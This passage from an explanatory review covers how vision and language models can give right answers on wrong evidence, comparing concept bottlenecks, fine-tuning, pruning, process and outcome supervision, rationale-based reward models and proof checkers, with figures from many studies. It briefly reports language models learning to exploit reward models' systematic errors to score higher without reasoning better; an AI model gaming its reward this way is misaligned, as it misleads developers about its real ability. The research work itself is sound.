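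*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead penalises each part of the list for carrying information beyond its own concept. This addresses leakage more directly than rounding does, but it doesn't ensure that the first network finds the concept in the right part of the image.

CLIP can imitate a concept bottleneck without concept labels. A user writes several descriptions of each category, and the model chooses the category whose descriptions are on average closest to the picture. To test whether the meaning of the descriptions matters, Li, Ma and Peng replaced the features in them with random strings of characters.

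| Model | ImageNet accuracy with real concepts | With random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 67.5% | 68.6% |
| Li, Ma and Peng's method | 70.5% | 68.3% |

Random strings can work because each description normally also includes the category's name. The real concepts added nothing to the first two models' accuracy, so presenting them as the reasons for a prediction would be misleading. The third model's accuracy fell by 2.2 points when random strings replaced the concepts. The effect is small, but because it appears in the model's answers, it is some of the best evidence that the training changed more than the heatmaps.

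### Side effects of fine-tuning and pruning

Most engineers who adapt a vision-language model use none of these methods and just fine-tune it for accuracy. Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects the evidence models rely on, using four models, four image collections and three ways of fine-tuning. Average accuracy rose from 53.7% to between 72.5% and 81.6%, depending on the method. Average prediction trustworthiness fell from 71.3% to between 64.8% and 68.0%. The pattern also held on images corrupted with noise, frost and other effects.

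If accuracy rises, the share of right answers that are based on the right evidence can fall even when the number of such answers doesn't. Multiplying this share by accuracy gives the percentage of all images for which both the answer and the evidence were right. The table gives this percentage for two of the models, before and after fine-tuning all of their weights.

| Model and images | Accuracy | Prediction trustworthiness | Both right |
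|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on ImageNet, before | 63.3% | 87.1% | 55.1% |
| CLIP on ImageNet, after | 81.2% | 83.0% | 67.4% |
| ALBEF on Caltech-101, before | 77.0% | 76.3% | 58.8% |
| ALBEF on Caltech-101, after | 95.9% | 49.0% | 47.0% |

On ImageNet, fine-tuning added more than twice as many correctly classified images with right evidence as with wrong evidence. The newly correct images may be harder ones, with small objects that a heatmap easily misses. So the lower share of right evidence on ImageNet doesn't prove that the model switched to worse evidence on images it already got right.

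That explanation does not fit ALBEF, another vision-language model. Fine-tuning lowered the percentage of images with both a right answer and right evidence by 11.8 points, but only 4.1% of the answers were wrong afterwards. So for at least 7.7% of the images, the answer must have stayed right while the heatmap moved off the object. If the heatmaps are faithful, fine-tuning made the model rely on worse evidence for those images.

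Some fine-tuning targets visual evidence, for example by rewarding a model for giving an object's location along with its answer. Chen and colleagues tested three such models on VIGOR, their benchmark of concepts and masks. The largest improvement over the original models was 0.2 points in average precision and 0.4 in pointing accuracy. The researchers suggest that this training teaches a model to output the right location without changing where it attends when it processes a word. Attention may not show what evidence a model uses, so the models could have come to rely on better evidence without the benchmark detecting it.

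Pruning can also affect the evidence a model relies on. In a 2026 study of first-person video, Wang and colleagues used an existing method, ECoFLaP, to prune 20% of the weights in the image part of an action-recognition model. Accuracy on verbs fell from 38.1% to 23.2%, and the share of videos with both a right answer and a right heatmap fell from 9.4% to 7.0%. Prediction trustworthiness rose from 27.2% to 32.0%, because the model lost a larger proportion of its right answers with wrong evidence than of those with right evidence.

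The researchers then designed a pruning method that uses the model's heatmaps to estimate which weights process the object and which process the background. At the same nominal level of pruning, verb accuracy was 35.9% and the share with both right was 9.7%. This comparison favors the new method, which saved only 12% of the computation, against 23% for ECoFLaP. But the new method also did better than ECoFLaP when it pruned 25% of the weights and saved 22% of the computation. Verb accuracy was then 31.9%, and the share with both right was again 9.7%.

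Leaving the heatmaps out of the 20% version lowered verb accuracy from 35.9% to 32.9%, but the share with both a right answer and a right heatmap barely changed, going from 9.7% to 9.8%. The new method's advantage over ECoFLaP on that second measure therefore probably came from how it divides the pruning among the layers, rather than from the heatmaps themselves.

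## Training language models to reason correctly

Developers can train a language model on its written reasoning as well as its answers. The simplest method, outcome supervision, bases the reward for a written solution only on whether the final answer is right.

Suppose a bakery fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 15 rolls. A model writes two solutions to the question of how many rolls are left:

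- **Solution A:** 6 × 8 = 46. 46 − 15 = 33.
- **Solution B:** 6 × 8 = 48. 48 − 15 = 32.

The right answer is 33. Solution A reaches it because its two errors cancel, so it receives the full reward. Solution B contains only one error but receives none. Reinforcement learning then makes everything in Solution A more likely, including the claim that 6 × 8 is 46.

One lucky solution does little harm, because the same multiplication error will usually lead to wrong answers in other problems. A flawed method that often gives the right answer is more harmful, because outcome supervision keeps rewarding it.

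### Labelling and scoring the steps

Process supervision rewards correct steps as well. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a school mathematics problem, a reference solution and a model's solution. The annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. That step and all later ones counted as incorrect, and all earlier ones as correct. By this rule, both steps of Solution A are incorrect, but only the second step of Solution B is.

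These labels train a process reward model, a second language model that reads a solution up to some step and estimates the probability that everything so far is correct. An outcome reward model has the same form, but it learns from labels that mark every step "correct" if the final answer is right, so both steps of Solution A would count as correct.

*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities for its steps. If nine steps score 0.99 and one scores 0.05, the product is about 0.05, whereas the average is about 0.90. Multiplying therefore exposes a single bad step that averaging would hide, but it also lowers the scores of long solutions.

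Uesato and colleagues used the scores in two ways. To choose an answer, they generated 96 solutions to a problem, added up the scores of the solutions that reached the same answer, and took the answer with the highest total. To train the model, they built solutions one step at a time, generating 96 candidates for each step and keeping the one with the highest score. They then trained the model to imitate these solutions.

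Human labels for reasoning steps are expensive. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes an automatic substitute. A model continues from a given step many times, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Most continuations from "6 × 8 = 46" would reach a wrong answer, so that step would score low. The method should work less well on yes-or-no questions, where about half the continuations from a bad step could be right by chance.

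### The founding experiments

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. They treated imitation of human solutions as a form of process supervision, because the model learns every step, not just the answer. For each version of the model, annotators checked the steps in 200 solutions with correct answers. In the last column, the lower figure in brackets counts only solutions that both annotators faulted, and the higher figure counts those that at least one faulted.

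| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
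| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Reward from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then reward from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Models trained by rewarding right answers gave about as many right answers as models trained to imitate human solutions, but more of those answers were reached through flawed steps. The size of that difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed.

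Surprisingly, the outcome reward models' scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels they had learned from. This is probably because wrong steps in school arithmetic rarely lead to right answers, so the best way to predict whether an answer will be right is to check whether the steps so far are sound. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to this set of problems. But it explains the sixth row, where a model given only final-answer labels and five worked examples had flawed steps in just 5.5% of its right answers.

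In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues extended process supervision with PRM800K, a collection of solutions in which human experts labelled each step. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits them with being the first to show that checking steps separately improves mathematical reasoning. Uesato and colleagues had found that replacing the outcome reward model with a process reward model only slightly lowered the share of wrong answers, from 14.8% to 14.1%.

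Process reward models also make mistakes. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing models usually fail to generalise to problems harder than those in the common training collections. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a language model trained directly on their scores can learn to exploit their systematic errors. The language model can then earn higher scores without reasoning any better.

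### Whether rewarding answers is enough

Most developers of reasoning models have nevertheless relied on final answers that a program can check. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls this the standard way to produce strong step-by-step reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether it also makes the reasoning more correct.

The dispute began with results on Pass@K, the share of questions for which at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that models trained this way beat the same models without this training on a single attempt, but that the models without it caught up when both had many attempts. They concluded that the training only makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find.

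Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. They count an attempt as a success only if the answer and the reasoning are both right. Suppose an untrained model solves a problem soundly in 1% of attempts and reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning in another 2%. In 100 attempts, it has a 95% chance of at least one right answer (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) but a 63% chance of at least one sound solution (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

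By this stricter measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its untrained version at every number of attempts up to 1,024. In a separate training run, the reasoning began to improve early. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and Wen and colleagues checked its reliability by hand. But automatic graders often miss errors behind right answers, so the exact scores are less trustworthy than the comparison between the two models.

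They also offer a proof that rewarding answers improves reasoning. It concerns a common training method, GRPO, which generates a group of attempts at a question and compares each reward with the group's average. The difference, divided by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, is called the advantage. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that such an attempt gives the right answer, and β the same chance for an attempt with flawed reasoning. With a large enough group, the average advantages are:

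correct reasoning: (1 − p) × (α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p × (α − β) / σ

If α is greater than β, correct reasoning has a positive average advantage and flawed reasoning has a negative one, so correct reasoning should become more common. For example, with p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the average reward is 0.42 and σ is 0.494. The average advantage is then 0.97 for correct reasoning and −0.24 for flawed reasoning.

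The proof treats all flawed reasoning as one group, so it doesn't rule out training that reinforces a particular shortcut. Suppose that in this example a tenth of all attempts use a shortcut that gives the right answer 95% of the time, while flawed attempts as a whole still succeed 30% of the time. The shortcut's average advantage is (0.95 − 0.42)/0.494, or 1.07. Training would reinforce the shortcut more strongly than correct reasoning, even though both of the theorem's inequalities hold.

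*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) takes the opposing side. It concerns the pitfalls of outcome supervision in mathematics, where a right answer can hide an unsound solution.

Later evidence suggests that the answer depends on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared mathematics problems with a task in which a model decides which of two responses is better and explains its choice. In mathematics, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model tested. When judging responses, the models often made the right choice but gave a flawed critique. The difference again arises because the right choice between two responses is easier to guess than the answer to a mathematics problem. In the notation of the proof, β is close to zero for mathematics problems and at least about one half for a choice between two responses.

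This also fits the physics solutions from Humanity's Last Exam, where nearly all correct answers had a valid argument. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems a reasonable way to improve mathematical reasoning, but a poor one when a model can easily guess the answer.

### Judges that choose correctly for the wrong reasons

Developers train language models using judgements about which of two responses is better. A model that supplies these judgements is also called a reward model, though it usually judges whole responses instead of steps. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that list their reasons before giving a verdict.

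The researchers started with pairs of responses where human experts had recorded which one they preferred and why. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate points, dropping vague ones, and the researchers kept cases with three to seven points. The model under test lists five reasons, and another model matches them to the expert's points. Each reason can match at most one point, so one broad reason can't count for several. Rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' points that the model's reasons match.

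In one case, a user wanted advertisements for "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters. The expert preferred response B and made four points:

- A never mentions the name "Tips".
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
- A exceeds the limit.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. The larger model, o3, made three of the four points. None of o3-mini's reasons matched any of the four. It praised B's emojis and the heading that promised fewer than 100 characters, without checking the length.

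Across the whole collection, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern. The measure changed little when a different model did the matching, and it ranked models similarly on creative writing with different annotators (a correlation of 0.85).

The best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. A valid reason that the expert didn't mention earns no credit, so this score doesn't show how many of the model's reasons were wrong. Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means that a model deliberately pretends to share its developers' goals, which these experiments don't test.

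The researchers then trained reward models with the product of two rewards. The first is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, so the product is 0 whenever the verdict is wrong, however good the reasons. The second measures how many of the expert's points the model recovers and how near the top of its list they are. For each of the model's reasons that matches an expert point, the researchers calculate the fraction of matches among the reasons up to and including that one. They then add these fractions and divide the sum by the number of expert points. If the expert made four points and the model's first and third reasons match, the second reward is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the fourth and fifth match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16.

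Compared with rewarding only the verdict, this raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for a model with 14 billion parameters and from 80.3% to 84.6% for one with 30 billion. It changed the models' reasons much more than their accuracy.

| Measure | Before training | Reward for the verdict | Reward for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' points recovered | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
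| Experts' points recovered, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it with the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Rewarding the verdict alone made the reasons worse than before training. During training, both versions earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts, so a developer who watched only accuracy would not have noticed the decline. Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

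The reward was designed to increase the number of recovered points, so that gain is partly expected. The higher accuracy on separate benchmarks is better evidence, although the model also received more information from the experts for each example. The judge trained on reasons was also more useful for training another model. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a model trained with that judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the judge that learned from verdicts alone. On other difficult requests, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference that chance could explain.

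### Valid reasons for wrong answers

Training on reasons can also teach a model to write good arguments for whatever answer it gives. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained four small vision-language models to decide whether an image persuades viewers of a message. Before this training, the models often judged an image persuasive just because it showed a relevant object. For the message "Make coffee at home", for example, one model called an image persuasive because it showed a coffee machine, although people had found the image unpersuasive.

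Larger models wrote the training rationales after seeing the correct label. Their prompts varied in whether they called for only supporting evidence or opposing evidence too, and in whether they covered the whole scene or particular details. The small models learned to write such a rationale before answering yes or no.

Lee and colleagues counted a rationale as valid if the image supported its claims and the rationale supported the model's answer. They used GPT-6 Astra to check the first condition and GPT-5 to check the second. The table averages the results over the four models.

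| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid rationale | 32.9% | 58.9% |
| Right answer, invalid rationale | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Wrong answer, valid rationale | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| Wrong answer, invalid rationale | 21.8% | 5.9% |

The share of cases with both a right answer and a valid rationale rose by 26 percentage points. But after training, 74% to 81% of each model's wrong answers also had valid rationales. Based on the table, answers with valid rationales were right about 75% of the time, compared with about 72% for answers with invalid rationales, so a user could learn almost nothing about whether an answer was right by checking its rationale against the image.

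That is possible because most pictures contain something that supports either verdict. A model can accurately describe a picture of a serene park and argue coherently either that it will discourage people from fighting on social media or that it won't.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the cited evidence affected the answer. They edited each image to weaken that evidence and checked whether the model became less confident. Confidence fell in 75.1% of cases before training and 65.7% after, although for one of the four models, Gemma, the share rose from 63.4% to 69.3%. Irrelevant edits lowered confidence in 49.1% of cases, averaged over all the training methods. The trained models therefore still depended on the evidence they cited, but on average less than before. One possible reason for the decrease is that the training rationales mentioned many details, including unimportant ones.

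Rewarding only the right answer did worse on this test (59.2%). It also led some models to generate arguments that an image was persuasive and then answer "no". The training did not penalize this contradiction when the answer was right.

### When rationales lower accuracy

In the persuasion study, training on rationales led to about the same accuracy as training on labels alone. Rationales significantly improved accuracy for two of the four models, and the differences for the other two could be due to chance. Correcting faulty training rationales did not reliably improve accuracy, which rose slightly for two models and fell for two.

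Training on rationales can also make answers less accurate. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained Llama-2 7B on 18 language tasks, with and without rationales written by GPT-3.5. Adding the rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks but raised it by more than 40 percentage points on all four sets of mathematics problems. Harder tasks generally benefited more.

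The rationales did make the model's confidence more accurate on 12 tasks. Zhu and colleagues measured confidence by how many of ten attempts gave the same answer. On the five tasks with the largest improvement, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 51 percentage points to 6.

They also found losses with other models of similar age, but all of those models are much weaker than current ones. They had also applied outcome supervision to the training data by keeping only rationales that led to the right answer. Some flawed reasoning may therefore have passed the filter, although the quality was acceptable in a brief check.

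### Merging steps that several solutions share

A developer can also try to remove bad steps after training. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, propose a method called CRAFT, which assumes that correct steps recur across independent solutions while mistakes vary. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes five solutions to the same problem.
2. The program removes steps whose vocabulary is unusual compared with the rest.
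3. A language model turns each solution into a diagram of steps and the logical links between them.
4. The program merges the diagrams and drops links with little support.
5. A language model writes one new solution by following the merged diagram in order.

In tests with two small commercial models on two sets of logic problems and two of competition mathematics, CRAFT was more accurate than all twelve alternatives in seven of the eight combinations of model and problem set. With GPT-5.4-nano on OlympiadBench, one of the mathematics sets, its accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 57.6% for a majority vote and 44.1% for a single solution. The merged solutions had about 7 steps instead of 40.

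Agreement between solutions may explain only part of this gain. In a separate test of CRAFT's components on the same problems, accuracy was 60.6% with five solutions and 58.1% with one, when there was nothing to compare. Most of the improvement over an ordinary solution therefore seems to come from reorganising and rewriting the steps. The new solutions also scored higher on automatic measures of fluency, consistency and agreement with the problem, but these measures don't establish that every step is correct. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that on hard problems, all five solutions may share a mistake, which merging can reinforce.

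### Proof checkers as a source of reward

In mathematics, developers can avoid rewarding lucky derivations by using a proof checker. The model writes its argument in a formal language such as Lean and earns a reward only if the checker accepts every line. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* gives the main steps of a proof that A implies (B implies A):

1. Assume A.
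2. Assume B.
3. A is true, by line 1.
4. B implies A, by lines 2 and 3. This ends the assumption of B.

One more line of the same kind ends the assumption of A and completes the proof. If the model had justified line 3 by citing line 2, the checker would have rejected the proof, because line 2 states B. If training rewarded only the final answer, a model asked whether the statement is always true could earn full marks by guessing "yes". Solution A to the bakery problem would fail at its first line, because 6 × 8 = 46 has no proof.

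Formal tools can also supply step labels without human annotators. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes recent work that uses them to train models to check individual steps.

This approach requires an exact statement of the problem and fixed rules for what counts as a valid step. No such rules determine whether a picture is persuasive or whether a shadow on an X-ray is pneumonia. Even when a model answers questions from a set of documents, logic covers only part of the task. *PRO-Step* requires each step to follow from the earlier ones and to have support in the retrieved passages, so it trains a language model to judge both.

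Some of these tasks allow simpler automatic checks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* checks whether the output of each step has the form that the step declares. This can confirm that a step meant to return a date did return one, but not that the date is right. When a model takes many actions in a long task, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. Developers then have to estimate this from the task's outcome, so they can again credit an action for a success that was due to luck.
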